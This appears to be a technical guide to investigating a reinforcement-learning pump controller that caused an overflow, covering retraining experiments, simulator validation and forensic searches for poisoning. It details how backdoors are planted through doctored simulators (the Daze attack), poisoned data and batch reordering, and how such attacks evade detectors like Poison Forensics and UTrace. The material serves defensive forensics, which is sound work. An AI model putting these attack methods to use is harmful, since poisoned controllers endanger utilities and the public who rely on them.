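Later experiments can correct the simulator or remove suspected data. Adding experience is not a conclusive test, as the KataGo case shows. If the investigator adds the exact state from the night of the burst main to training and the failure disappears there, the controller may still fail at a slightly different level or pressure. The retrained controllers should therefore be tested across the whole mapped failure region and on some new variations. The investigator should also decide beforehand what counts as a recurrence, because otherwise it is easy to dismiss a failure that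 has moved to a slightly different state.

Thomas and colleagues offer a template for making these comparisons fairly, though they designed it to judge test suites rather than investigate accidents. For each setting they trained ten normal agents and ten with a deliberate fault, such as fewer training iterations. They paired the agents by seed, so both agents in a pair trained on the same sequence of starting conditions. They compared each pair's successes and failures using Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. They counted a fault as detected if at least half the pairs differed significantly, leaving out pairs in which the normal agent did worse.

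An investigator can also use Fisher's test to compare whole controllers. Suppose the failure returns in 14 of 20 controllers trained by the original process, but only 3 of 20 that had more experience of full tanks and low demand. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in a thousand experiments. The extra experience almost certainly helped, although the test doesn't show whether it filled a gap in training or overwrote a backdoor.

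A result with no recurrences is easy to overrate. The bound for clean test episodes applies to retrained controllers too. For 20 controllers, the highest recurrence rate p still compatible with no recurrences at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

The original process could therefore still produce the failure in up to about 14% of runs. Lowering that limit to 5% requires 59 controllers without a recurrence, and 1% requires 299. If one training run needs 10,000 episodes at the speed of the simulated water network, it takes one machine more than eight days, so 299 runs would take nearly seven machine-years.

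A flaw that rarely recurs in training could still be an accident. If a vendor trains a separate controller for each of 200 stations and 1% of runs produce the flaw, about two stations will have it, and investigators will hear about it when one of them floods. A single recurrence can be more informative than 20 runs without the flaw if the suspect could not have altered the data, code or simulator used in that run.

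## Testing whether the simulator was wrong

Training a controller more on the failing state does not help if the simulator is wrong about that state, for example if the simulated relief valve opens when the real one sticks. To blame the simulator, an investigator has to find an error relevant to the incident and show that controllers trained with that error corrected don't fail.

### How a simulator error becomes a controller failure

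Developers usually judge a simulator by its average accuracy. But a training algorithm favours whatever actions score best, including those that score well only because the simulator is wrong. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which a policy can then learn to visit repeatedly.

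*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a robotic fish, describes a simulator that was reliable only for moderate swimming movements because it left out much of the turbulence around the body. When a policy could control the motor directly, it commanded an oscillation too rapid for the real motor to reproduce. The researchers suggest that a policy can gain reward from any behaviour the simulator can't penalise, but they never ran the unconstrained policy on the physical robot and say their experiments don't prove this in general.

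The heating network in Darmstadt fits this account. In simulation, the learned controller cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Lademann and colleagues report that on the real plant it cost 8.6 cents, compared with 8.3 under the old rules. The simulator had correctly predicted the old controller's temperature deviation, but that was weak evidence of its accuracy under the learned controller, which took the plant into different states. An ordinary mismatch between the simulator and the plant could produce the same numbers, so they don't prove that the controller exploited a simulator error.

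Operators would normally notice this kind of exploitation early, because a controller that earned more reward in the simulator by filling the tank would fill it every night. A failure in a rare state more likely means that the controller learned a wrong response to a situation that only an outside event, such as a burst main, can cause. The training log can help distinguish the two cases, because the tank should be full more often as training progresses if the controller was learning to fill it.

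### Replaying the logged actions

The investigator sets the simulator to the plant's logged state shortly before the incident, applies the logged pump commands instead of running the controller, and compares the computed levels and pressures with the measured ones. The simulation has to include the burst main at the right time and place. Otherwise the computed and measured values would differ even if the simulator's physics were perfect.

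Suppose the pumps deliver 300 cubic metres an hour into a tank of 400 square metres while the town draws 10. The level starts at 4.6 metres and rises by 72.5 centimetres an hour. In the simulator, a valve stops the rise at 4.8 metres, but the real tank keeps filling until it overflows at 5. The computed and measured levels agree for about 17 minutes, and after 33 minutes they are 20 centimetres apart. If the investigator had instead restarted the simulator from the measured level every minute, each prediction would have been wrong by at most about 1.2 centimetres, which the noise of a level sensor could hide.

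The comparison therefore needs several horizons, such as a minute, ten minutes, an hour and six hours. A common measure is

E(h) = (1/n) Σⱼ |ŝⱼ(t + h) − sⱼ(t + h)| / σⱼ,

where ŝⱼ and sⱼ are the predicted and measured values of reading j at a time h after the start, σⱼ is that reading's standard deviation, and n is the number of readings. A useful yardstick is the error of a forecast that nothing will change. A simulator that does worse than this at some horizon has no predictive value there.

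Long horizons can mislead in the other direction. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) compared successive releases of a simulated double pendulum, a chaotic system. Thirteen pairs of releases ended up far apart, as if the physics had changed. But after the first step they had differed only by a rounding error of at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which then grew tenfold every 32 steps. A water tank isn't chaotic, but a power grid close to instability could also magnify small differences.

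Errors in the starting state have a similar effect. *R2S-Eval* (2026), which replays robots' recorded movements in a simulator, notes that a slight error in an object's position can turn a real success into a simulated failure. It therefore makes up to eight attempts with slightly different positions and stops when one succeeds. An investigator should also try nearby starting levels and demands but report every result, because stopping at the first match would bias the test towards judging the simulator accurate.

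No simulator matches a plant exactly, so the investigator repeats the replay on several hundred ordinary nights. If the error after half an hour is below 6 centimetres on 99% of them, an error of 20 centimetres on the night of the incident stands out. Simulators also tend to be less accurate in unusual conditions, so the comparison should include past days when pipes burst or operators flushed them. If the simulator was just as wrong on those days, that error is less informative.

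Grid engineers were using this method in the 1990s. On August 10, 1996, a blackout in western North America affected 7.49 million customers. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) set the region's standard grid model to the power flows measured before the blackout and replayed the sequence of events. The model grid stayed stable as its oscillations died away, whereas the oscillations on the real grid had grown until major lines disconnected.

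Among other faults, the model oversimplified the controls of a direct-current link and left out the automatic system that raises the output of power stations after a loss of generation. After four corrections, the simulated oscillations still died away too readily, so the engineers also added electric motors to the model's representation of customers' equipment. The replay then matched the recording well. Just before the grid broke up, the recorded oscillation had a frequency of 0.217 hertz and a damping of −7.62%, where a negative value means growth. The simulated figures were 0.208 hertz and −6.35%.

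The engineers kept changing the model until it fitted, so the fit doesn't prove that each change was right. A corrected simulator needs to be tested on a second event that wasn't used to correct it.

Investigators may find an existing record of normal simulator error for US power grids, though a water utility may not have one. In its *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026), FERC, the federal energy regulator, approved a standard that requires grid planners to compare their models with the grid's actual behaviour at least every 24 months.

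### Locating the error

*Physical AI* (2026) divides the differences between simulation and reality into three kinds. In a dynamics gap, the simulator computes the wrong next state, which investigators can test for by replaying the same commands. In an observation gap, the controller's readings differ from those it had in training. For instance, the simulator might supply the tank level instantly when the plant's network takes two minutes. Investigators can find this gap by comparing sensor readings in matching states and measuring the delay. In an objective gap, the simulator counts something as a success that isn't one. For example, a program that checks for overflow only on the hour would miss a 20-minute spill between checks.

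Known physical relations, such as the water balance of a tank, can narrow the search further. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael planted 15 faults in two simulated mechanisms, such as a mass of 1.3 instead of the specified 1.0, and checked which known relations, including conservation of energy, no longer held. With noise-free data, the method found all 15 faults and the relation that each one broke, and raised no alarm on two fault-free simulators. In all seven cases where a single incorrect constant caused the fault, it also identified that constant. With slight noise, it found 12 faults and identified only two of the constants, so it suits comparisons between simulators better than comparisons with plant logs.

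The training run is poor evidence that the simulator was right. In the same study, the researchers sped up learning by adding a reward based on the mechanism's energy. Computing that energy with a mass that was wrong by up to 100% made almost no difference to how well the controller learned.

Once the investigator suspects a component, its documents can help show where the error came from. FERC-approved definitions distinguish model verification, which checks a model's structure and settings against the equipment's documents, from model validation, which checks its results against measurements. If the simulated valve follows the manufacturer's data sheet but the real one sticks, the model passes verification and fails validation, and the fault may lie with maintenance. If the simulated valve doesn't follow the data sheet, someone has to explain where its settings came from.

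A large simulator error may have nothing to do with the failure. For a quick check, the investigator runs the simulator from the incident state with every pump on and again with every pump off, and adds up the training reward for each run. The investigator then repeats both runs with the valve stuck. If running the pumps earns more reward only when the valve opens, the error could have taught the controller to run them. If running the pumps earned less reward in the original simulator, the valve error is a poor explanation for the failure.

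### Searching for other errors

A replay tests only the path that the plant took that night. To find other errors that matter, one would look for the policy π whose performance differs most between the plant M and the simulator M̂, meaning the policy that maximises

|V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|,

where V_π is the total reward that π can expect. Measuring this directly would mean trying out every policy on the plant. Dann and colleagues replace it with an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, in which a program earns reward for reaching states and actions where the simulator predicts badly. The reward r_err(s, a) is the distance between the next states that the plant produces and those that the simulator produces. If V*_err is the highest total error that any policy can collect, they prove that

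max over π |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)| ≤ γ L V*_err,

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards and L limits how sharply the expected reward changes from one state to a neighbouring one.

The researchers describe this as a way to find the worst policy for a simulator, but the theorem gives only an upper limit, so the program may collect errors that don't affect reward. They mention a television showing static in the background, which a simulator could predict badly without harming any policy. An investigator should therefore treat the search results as a list of places to inspect.

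In one demonstration, an agent had to cross a square through a narrow gap in a wall, where a strong wind pushed it downwards. A simulator built from random movements predicted the wind badly because few of those movements passed through the gap. The error estimate was highest at the wall and in the gap, so the method collected more data there, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

The researchers then built simulators for four standard control tasks and trained new policies entirely inside them. Those policies performed close to the best possible level in all four real tasks, which were themselves simulations. Policies trained in conventionally built simulators failed in three of the four. The two methods differed in how they fitted the simulator as well as in where they collected data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of seeking out errors.

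The error-seeking program has to act on the real system, and no water utility would let it experiment on a live network. An investigator could instead run it on an independently built simulator and check each disagreement between the two simulators against plant records or a bench test of the component. This would miss any error that both simulators share.

### Defects in an honest release

An investigator who looks closely at a simulator will probably find defects, whether or not they caused the failure. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael compared 350 pairs of releases of widely used simulators and found no sign that anyone had changed the physics. They did find that Reacher, a simulated robot arm, takes its joint angles and fingertip position from slightly different moments. The discrepancy is about six parts in a billion and does not affect anyone's results.

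Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found more serious defects in the Robotic World Model, a neural network that simulates the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Its developers had released their code, one trained network and a recording of 10,000 steps, or 200 seconds of walking. The recording consists of ten episodes, but the column that should mark where each one ends contains only zeros. Singh found the boundaries by looking for rows in which every joint speed and command was exactly zero. The released code cuts the recording into 9,961 overlapping training windows, and 352 of them (3.5%) join the end of one episode to the start of the next. In 32 comparisons, these faulty windows never made a simulator measurably worse.

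Another defect was in the evaluation code, which fed the simulator each command one step late. This raised the measured one-step-ahead error by 55%. Nothing in the code looked wrong, and Singh noticed the problem only by asking what the recorded numbers could physically mean. An investigator replaying a plant's log could easily make the same mistake and blame the simulator for the resulting error.

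The documents also give different training lengths. The configuration file gives 500 iterations, the paper gives 2,500, and the released network is tagged 5,000. One value stored in that network would have taken at least 45,737 iterations to reach from the released starting point. After an accident, a network that the published training procedure can't produce would look like evidence of tampering. The first author said the mismatch arose because the released code was several revisions removed from the code that had trained the network, and Singh accepted this as a gap in the documentation.

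The recording also contains no falls, and this probably did more harm. Singh trained new simulators on it and then trained walking policies inside them. Three of these policies fell in at most 0.2% of episodes in these simulators, but fell every time in a separate physics model. They also strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the developers' own policy did. A simulator built from a water utility's logs could have the same weakness if the tank never overflowed during the recording.

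Better predictions did not lead to better walking. Singh made 18 copies of the released network and trained each one briefly on data from the physics model. All 18 then predicted that model more accurately one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed. Running the developers' policy inside each copy better predicted which ones would produce walking policies, though this test may only have measured how much each copy had changed from the original. The heating network shows the risk of relying on such a test, because its simulator was accurate for the old, trusted controller but not for the new one.

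The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground. It used no hardware, and Singh built the physics model that served as reality. Even the best policies trained in the released network fell in at least about a third of episodes, and Singh traced some of the failures to design mistakes in the new simulators. The main statistical tests of whether any accuracy measure predicts walking were inconclusive. The defects in the release are better established, since anyone can check them in the files.

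### Correcting the simulator and retraining

To find out whether the valve error caused the failure, the investigator corrects the simulated valve, changes nothing else and trains new controllers. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar comparison on laboratory hardware. A policy trained on a poor model of the equipment succeeded in simulation but was brittle in the laboratory, while one trained on an accurate model was more robust. The two models differed in more than one way, so the result doesn't show which error caused the brittleness.

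The corrected simulator must give the controller as much training in the failing state as the original did. If it gives more, the failure might disappear because the controller was undertrained in that state before. The correction can also reduce this training by accident. For example, if the correction makes the simulated valve stick, the tank overflows. If an overflow ends the episode, the controller trains on fewer steps with a full tank. The investigator can start the same number of episodes from the failing state in both simulators and then count the visits to that state in the training logs.

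Varying the simulator and the number of visits separately helps tell the causes apart. The table lists the results expected in the simplest cases. "Extra visits" means more training in the failing state.

| Cause | Original simulator, extra visits | Corrected simulator, same visits | Corrected simulator, extra visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertraining | Failure disappears | Failure returns | Failure disappears |
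| Simulator error | Failure returns | Failure disappears | Failure disappears |
| Both | Failure returns | Failure returns | Failure disappears |
| Faulty or poisoned reward | Failure returns | Failure returns | Failure returns |

Real results will be proportions of many training runs, so they need the same statistical care as any other retraining experiment.

Correcting one valve is easy when the simulator is a set of equations. If it is a neural network, the correction requires more training, which can change its predictions everywhere. In Singh's experiments, the released network stopped producing policies that walked after only 20 small updates. The investigator should therefore check that the retrained controllers still handle ordinary nights before concluding anything about the rare night.

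When nobody can say which part of the simulator is wrong, investigators can replace all of it with one that another team built. The new simulator should first pass the replay test on the incident, and its builders should not have relied on the original's data files or component settings. If the failure disappears, some part of the original simulator contributed to it, but the experiment doesn't identify which. If the failure returns, the two simulators may share an error, or the cause may lie in the reward, the learning method or the controller's inputs.

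Even a clear result doesn't show how the error got there. An engineer might have copied the valve's opening pressure from an old data sheet, or an insider might have changed it so that controllers would learn to overfill the tank. The number in the file and the controllers trained on it would be the same in both cases. The size of the error doesn't reliably indicate intent either, because accidental errors can have large effects. While calibrating the robotic fish, the researchers found that some combinations of settings unintentionally made the simulated fish swim backwards when its tail was driving it forwards. A saboteur would have good reason to choose a small and plausible change.

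## Searching the training environment and data for poisoning

A saboteur can change the relief valve's opening pressure in a simulator by editing one number, and the training log then looks like the log of an honest run with that pressure setting. Other attacks have to interfere with training thousands of times, and each interference can leave a record that doesn't fit the physics, the reward function or the rest of the data. An investigator with the training log, the data and the code can search for these records.

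### The Daze attack

Rathbun and colleagues carried out Daze, the closest published case to a poisoned plant controller, using only a doctored simulator. Earlier backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning altered the rewards, but many robot simulators only receive an action and return the next state, and the customer's own code computes the reward. Under Daze, a controller that ignores the trigger temporarily loses control of the simulated machine, which lowers its reward.

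Suppose a vendor's simulator of the pumping station contains this attack, with a maintenance flag as the trigger and "all pumps on" as the target action. Training would go as follows:

1. On most steps, the simulator carries out the controller's command and returns the correct readings.
2. On a random 1% of steps, it also sets the maintenance flag in the readings it returns.
3. If the controller responds by ordering all the pumps on, the simulator returns the same readings with the flag cleared. It doesn't advance the simulation, so the response costs the controller nothing.
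4. If the controller orders anything else, the simulator discards that command and the next seven and switches pumps at random instead. It puts a different mark on the readings until this ends.

Random pumping causes low pressure and overflows, which the unaltered reward function penalizes, so the controller learns to order all the pumps on whenever the flag appears. Every reward in the log is correct, and the simulated hydraulics never change. The attack only makes the simulator carry out different commands from the ones the controller gives.

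Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy in such a simulator always takes the target action when the trigger appears and is also the best policy for the ordinary task. The proof assumes that acting at random is never optimal, which should hold for almost any plant. Real training rarely finds the best policy, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

The three simulated robots described earlier took the target action in 92 to 99% of triggered states, although the trigger had appeared on only 1% of their training steps. Without the trigger, they largely kept their normal performance. Compared with clean controllers, average reward was 6% lower for a running robot, 11% higher for a hopping one and about the same for a robot arm, and these differences were similar to the variation between runs of the same kind. On the hopping robot, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time with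 the trigger on only 0.25% of steps when the researchers doubled the length of the punishment.

The researchers also put poisoned controllers on two real robots. One had to cross an intersection, and the other had to carry a ball on a plate to a table. The trigger was a small plus-shaped piece of foam hanging in front of the camera. When it was there, the first robot drove into another robot, and the second turned sharply, hit a wall and dropped the ball. The success rates for these tasks, 92% and 93%, come from simulation. The real-robot evidence consists of videos and speed plots from two runs per task, so it establishes that a backdoor can survive the move to hardware but not how reliably.

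A log full of sensor glitches and ignored commands isn't suspicious in itself, because developers often add random disturbances to a simulator. This practice, called domain randomization, is meant to help the controller cope with differences between the simulator and the real machine. Developers may blank out part of a camera image or replace some of the controller's actions. Rathbun and colleagues point out that an attacker could hide the trigger and the random actions among these disturbances. Developers may also run thousands of simulations at once, far more than anyone can inspect by eye.

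### Replaying the training log

An investigator can load each logged state into a trusted simulator, apply the logged command and compare the result with the next state in the log. If the original simulator ignored the command, the two should differ. This replay audit is an inference from how Daze works, and Rathbun and colleagues did not test it. They write that detection will need new techniques for finding correlations between the trigger, the target action and the steps on which the simulator ignores commands.

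A simple measure of the mismatch at step t is

e(t) = |s(t + 1) − f(s(t), a(t))| / σ,

where s(t) and a(t) are the logged state and command, f is the trusted simulator's prediction, and σ is the typical difference on steps that the investigator has reason to trust. Suppose the controller orders every pump off for 15 minutes while the town draws 100 cubic metres an hour from a tank of 400 square metres. The level should fall by about 6 centimetres. If the log has it rising by 12.5 centimetres, something pumped water into the tank.

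The investigator can then look for a command that would explain the change. Three pumps delivering 100 cubic metres an hour each would raise the level by exactly that much. There are only eight possible commands, so the investigator can easily try them all. If a command was substituted, the change should match one of the other seven, whereas an error in the hydraulics may match none. The test will miss about one substitution in eight, because a random choice sometimes picks the command that the controller gave.

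On steps where the controller obeyed the trigger, the simulator returns the same state without advancing, so the tank level doesn't change even though three pumps are running. If the readings include the time of day, the same time appears twice. An attacker could avoid these repeats by advancing the simulation with some sensible command, so the simulator may be poisoned even if no states repeat.

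Replaying a whole log takes about as much simulation as the original training, although many computers can share the work because each step is independent. Checking a random sample is cheaper. In the hopping-robot experiment, the simulator ignored the controller's commands on 0.3% of steps, in addition to the 1% of steps that carried the trigger. The chance that a random check of 1,000 steps misses all the ignored commands is

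(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The share of ignored commands ranged from 0.12% in one video game to 2.3% in the intersection task. At 0.12%, an investigator who checks 1,000 steps has a 30% chance of finding no ignored commands, and would need to check about 2,500 steps to lower that chance to 5%.

These figures hold only if the investigator recognises every altered step in the sample. If noise hides half of the 0.3%, a check of 1,000 steps finds none of the altered steps 22% of the time. Ignored commands come in runs, so 1,000 steps scattered across the log are better than 1,000 in a row. More of the checks should come from early in training, because the punishments generally become rarer as the controller learns the target action.

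Noise is the main obstacle. The two outcomes in the example differ by about 19 centimetres over 15 minutes but by only 1.25 centimetres over one minute, and simulated sensor noise could hide a difference that small. Replaying several consecutive commands together helps, as it does when replaying the incident, though the effects of random pumping may partly cancel out.

Unrecorded random draws cause a similar problem. The original simulator may have drawn a new demand, pipe roughness or pump efficiency at every step without logging it. The investigator can then only use the replay to check whether any plausible draw would produce the logged state. If the developers randomized these quantities widely, almost any next state is plausible and the audit has little power. The investigator might be able to recreate the draws from the seed, but only by running the simulator code that is under suspicion.

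In a long log, even a strict threshold produces many false alarms. The hopping robot trained for two million steps, so altering 0.3% of them changes 6,000 steps. If the mismatch on unaltered steps follows a normal distribution, a threshold of three standard deviations would flag about 5,400 of them by chance. Nearly half the alarms would then be false, even if the threshold caught every altered step.

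The pattern of the alarms is more informative than their number. False alarms should be scattered, or clustered where the two simulators model the physics differently. Legitimate randomization may replace commands often, but it shouldn't depend on which pumps the controller has just chosen. In the doctored simulator, commands after a maintenance flag take effect normally if the controller ordered all the pumps on, but fail for eight steps if it ordered anything else. Finding that dependence would be strong evidence that the code was steering the controller towards one action.

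Rewards are easier to audit because each is a single number that can usually be computed exactly from the state and action. The investigator recomputes every logged reward with a reviewed copy of the reward function and lists the mismatches. This check is worth doing for a pump controller even though it would not detect Daze. The older attacks that alter rewards took effect in at most 66% of triggered states on the three simulated robots, but they succeeded 88 to 100% of the time in video games, where the controller picks from a short list of actions, as the pump controller does.

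### Tracing a failure to the training data

The replay audit doesn't suit a controller that learned from a fixed file of plant records, because its training may not have involved a simulator. The investigator instead looks for the records that led it to learn the harmful action. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) describe a way to trace a single failure back to the poisoned examples in a training set. They built it for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.

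The method starts with the trained network, all its training data, the failing input x and the wrong output y. It then repeats three steps.

1. **Clustering.** For every training example, the program computes how the network's last layer would change if the network had to "forget" that example, meaning that it gave every category equal probability. It splits the examples into two clusters according to the direction of this change.
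2. **Unlearning.** The program briefly retrains the network to forget one cluster while keeping its answers on the remaining data.
3. **Pruning.** If the network is still at least as confident in the wrong output, the program treats the forgotten cluster as innocent and sets it aside.

The condition for pruning a cluster is

ℓ(F⁻(x), y) ≤ ℓ(F(x), y),

where F is the original network, F⁻ is the network after unlearning, and ℓ is a loss that falls as the network becomes more confident in y. In one test, the loss was 0.09 at the start. Forgetting an innocent cluster lowered it to 0.02, and forgetting the poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91. When the program can't prune anything else, it reports the remaining examples as the cause.

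Working with groups matters because poisoning needs many examples, and each one contributes little. When Shan and colleagues scored examples one at a time with influence functions, an older technique, precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that were flagged) both stayed below 69%. Their own method achieved at least 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 failures for each. Eight used image classifiers and one used a malware detector. The standard backdoor attacks poisoned one training example in ten, far more than an attacker targeting a plant may need.

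The method also includes a test for failures that poisoning didn't cause. An ordinary mistake tends to depend on the network's training as a whole, so forgetting either cluster changes it. If neither cluster can be pruned in the first round, the method rules out poisoning as the cause. The researchers tested this on 2,000 inputs that an attacker manipulated after training and on ordinary mistakes, and got no false positives. However, they tested the ordinary mistakes in samples of 100, and finding no false positives in a sample that size is still compatible with a false positive rate of about 3%.

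For the pumping station, the test should help if the failure comes from undertraining, because no particular group of records caused the controller to run the pumps. But it would wrongly flag records from forty nights of genuine overflow testing as poison, because making the controller forget them removes the failure. Shan and colleagues also warn that an attacker could design a failure to implicate an innocent supplier.

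The method assumes that the investigator has all the training data and that the attacker altered only that data, not any other part of the training process. If a vendor has deleted the poisoned rows, the program can search only the clean ones. The method should be easiest to apply to a controller that imitates operators by choosing one of eight pump combinations, because such a controller is a classifier, but nobody appears to have tried this.

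### Weaknesses and later methods

Plant records are very uneven because a station may run one pump on most nights and three on very few. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested Poison Forensics on an uneven image collection in which the attacker's target was one of the larger categories. Poison Forensics wrongly flagged 19% of the clean examples, while their own method, FLForensics, flagged 0.8%.

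FLForensics is mainly for federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and send only parameter updates to a central server. Several water utilities might build a shared controller this way. The server saves the model and the updates in some training rounds. After a failure, it gives each participant i a score,

sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾,

where wₜ is the model in round t, αₜ is the size of the training step and gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the participant's update. The score is high if the participant's updates pushed the model towards the wrong output y.

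An honest participant can also score highly. A utility with many genuine nights of heavy pumping pushes the model towards "all pumps on" in general. FLForensics therefore computes another score with an unrelated input in place of x. These honest participants score highly on both inputs, while a poisoner scores highly mainly on the failing one. Across five datasets and three attacks, the method classified 95 to 100% of participants correctly. Its version of the test for other causes correctly classified 48 of 50 failures caused by poisoning and 49 of 50 with other causes.

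Jia and colleagues argue that an attacker can evade FLForensics only by making the attack ineffective. When malicious participants attacked in a random fifth of rounds, FLForensics missed 35% of them, but the backdoor worked only 20% of the time. That rate may still be too high for a water utility, because an attacker who can show the trigger repeatedly needs the backdoor to work only once.

Another weakness of unlearning is that if poison comes from several sources, removing one leaves the others in place. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, also defeated unlearning with a single source. They gave the poisoned examples many random wrong labels, so the network was never very confident in the target output and unlearning the examples changed little. With one malicious data owner among ten, a detector that unlearned each owner's data in turn identified the malicious owner 22%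 of the time, compared with 99% for UTrace. The detector used a simpler form of unlearning than the full clustering procedure of Shan and colleagues, but both rely on the same approximation.

UTrace scores each data owner without removing any data. At several checkpoints, it computes the direction in which each training example pushes the network's parameters and compares it with the direction that would make the failure more likely. It adds up each example's agreement across checkpoints, then averages the highest scores for each owner. Two copies of a poisoned example both score highly, so spreading the poison around is less effective at hiding it. The server can store compressed versions of these directions during training, which allows a later search even if the owners have deleted their data.

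Clean-label attacks, which alter examples slightly but leave their labels correct, are harder to trace. On one such attack, UTrace caught the culprit half the time when there was a single malicious owner, and caught none when there were four. On another, it did worse than unlearning. UTrace can also fail if the network learned the harmful behaviour between checkpoints. Any of these tools may therefore miss a careful attacker, so an investigator with enough computing time should try more than one.

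### Controllers that generate their own experience

Tracing is more complicated if the controller learned by trial and error, because what it learns affects what it experiences next. An early night of reckless pumping may have taught it to avoid full tanks, so that it rarely saw one again. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) distinguishes two "what if" questions. They have the same answer for a fixed dataset but different answers for a learner that shapes its future data. An investigator at the pumping station could ask what would have happened without that night, assuming either that all later experience stayed the same or that it changed as a result.

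*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) makes the problem manageable by examining one point in training at a time. It covers PPO, a common algorithm that alternates between collecting experience and updating the controller. For a saved checkpoint, the method scores each record in the latest batch of experience by how much it pushed the controller towards a chosen action or a higher total reward. An investigator could apply it to the checkpoints just before and after the failure first appeared. The method would not score a record from a much earlier batch, even if that record had led the controller into the states where it learned the harmful action.

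*RL-IF* (2026) estimates how the outcome would change over several rounds if one record were missing. It uses these estimates to filter out unhelpful experience during training, so its value for tracing a backdoor is still uncertain.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) gives a reason for caution about all such scores. The study planted a trigger in a language model during reinforcement learning, then tested whether the standard methods could find the training runs responsible. Once the model had thoroughly learned the planted behaviour, the fluency of the text could serve as a proxy for it, so a high score didn't necessarily mean that the method had found the cause. The scores for a pump controller might similarly be highest for the nights with the largest rewards. The investigator can check by scoring an ordinary action in the same way. If the same nights rank highest, the ranking is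 weak evidence about the failure.

For robots that learn from human demonstrations, *CUPID* (2025) estimates the effect of a training pair, state s and action a, on the probability that the robot takes action a′ in state s′:

Ψ = −∇log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a),

where π is the policy, ℓ is the training loss, and H describes how the loss curves around the final parameters. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight in training would make a′ more likely. The method then combines these values over whole runs, weighted by reward, to score each demonstration. *ATHENA* (2026) likewise argues that scores should reflect how the robot performs over a whole task instead of its error at each step. That suits a plant, where the decisive mistake may come hours before the overflow. But CUPID's formula is a form of the influence function, the technique that did poorly when Shan and colleagues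 used it to trace backdoors. Its scores are better for choosing which operators' records to inspect than for accusing anyone.

### Comparing the code with reviewed versions

Searching the code can be quicker than searching the data. The investigator collects the simulator, reward function, training program and libraries from the original run and compares them line by line with independently reviewed versions. The insider's bonus for running every pump into a full tank would appear as a few added lines in the reward file.

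Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators for this reason, though they warn that code analysis is not infallible. Their attack fits into a small wrapper around an ordinary simulator, and a reviewer can look for two of its features even without a clean copy of the code. First, the wrapper compares the controller's command with one fixed action. A physics simulator needs the command to compute the next state, but it has no obvious need for that comparison. Second, the wrapper stores whether it has just shown the trigger and how many more commands to ignore. Legitimate code for simulating communication failures might keep a similar counter, so these features justify further investigation but don't prove poisoning.

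A vendor may supply the simulator only as a compiled program, which is much harder to read than source code. If the source code is available, the investigator can compile it and run both programs with the same seed and commands. They should produce the same states, apart from tiny rounding differences. If added code draws from the simulator's random number generator, its first draw shifts all the later ones and the outputs soon diverge. A short comparison isn't enough, because an attacker could keep the code inactive until the simulator has run for a million steps or detects that it is on the customer's computer.

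Most differences between the approved version and the one used in training will probably be innocent. Developers fix bugs, tune settings and forget to record which version they used, as Singh's audit of the walking-robot simulator found. The investigator can test a suspicious change by training controllers with and without it. Finding no differences doesn't rule out poisoning, because the review may have missed an attack already in the approved version.

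The training program deserves as much attention as the simulator. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) deals with backdoors that an attacker puts into individual components of a reinforcement-learning system, or adds after training. In either case, the logged experience could be free of tampering. An investigator who has the full data, code and seed can repeat the final stretch of training from the last checkpoint and compare the resulting weights with the released ones. Small differences are normal because some graphics processors add numbers in a varying order, but a new response to the maintenance flag would be abnormal.

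### Attacks that leave the data clean

Even unpoisoned data can produce a harmful controller if an attacker chooses its order during training. Shan and colleagues exclude such attacks from their method because the attacker needs access to the training process. They cite 2021 work by Shumailov and colleagues on manipulating training by reordering data.

Training programs usually process the data in small batches. Each batch B changes the network's parameters θ by

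θ ← θ − η ∇ℓ(B; θ),

where η is the size of the step. Honest programs shuffle the data, so that pushes in odd directions tend to cancel out. An attacker can instead write a poisoned batch P, keep it out of the training data, and search the genuine records for a batch B that minimises

‖∇ℓ(B; θ) − ∇ℓ(P; θ)‖.

Training on B then moves the parameters in nearly the same direction as training on P would have. Repeating this can teach the network to respond to a trigger that appears nowhere in its data. A search for poisoned records would find none, because every record is genuine, and audits of the simulator and reward would find nothing wrong.

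Controllers that learn by trial and error may be open to a similar attack. If the algorithm randomly samples transitions from a replay buffer for each update, altered code could favour those that push the controller towards the target action. This is an extrapolation from the work on classifiers.

Any surviving evidence is in the order of the training batches. An investigator with a record of the batches can run the reviewed shuffling code with the recorded seed and see whether it produces the same sequence. If it doesn't, someone may have changed the code, or the recorded seed may be wrong. Without the seed, the investigator can still test whether some training records came up too often or too close together for a random shuffle. If the failure disappears after retraining with a new seed, that is weaker evidence, because the same thing would happen if the original run had been unlucky.

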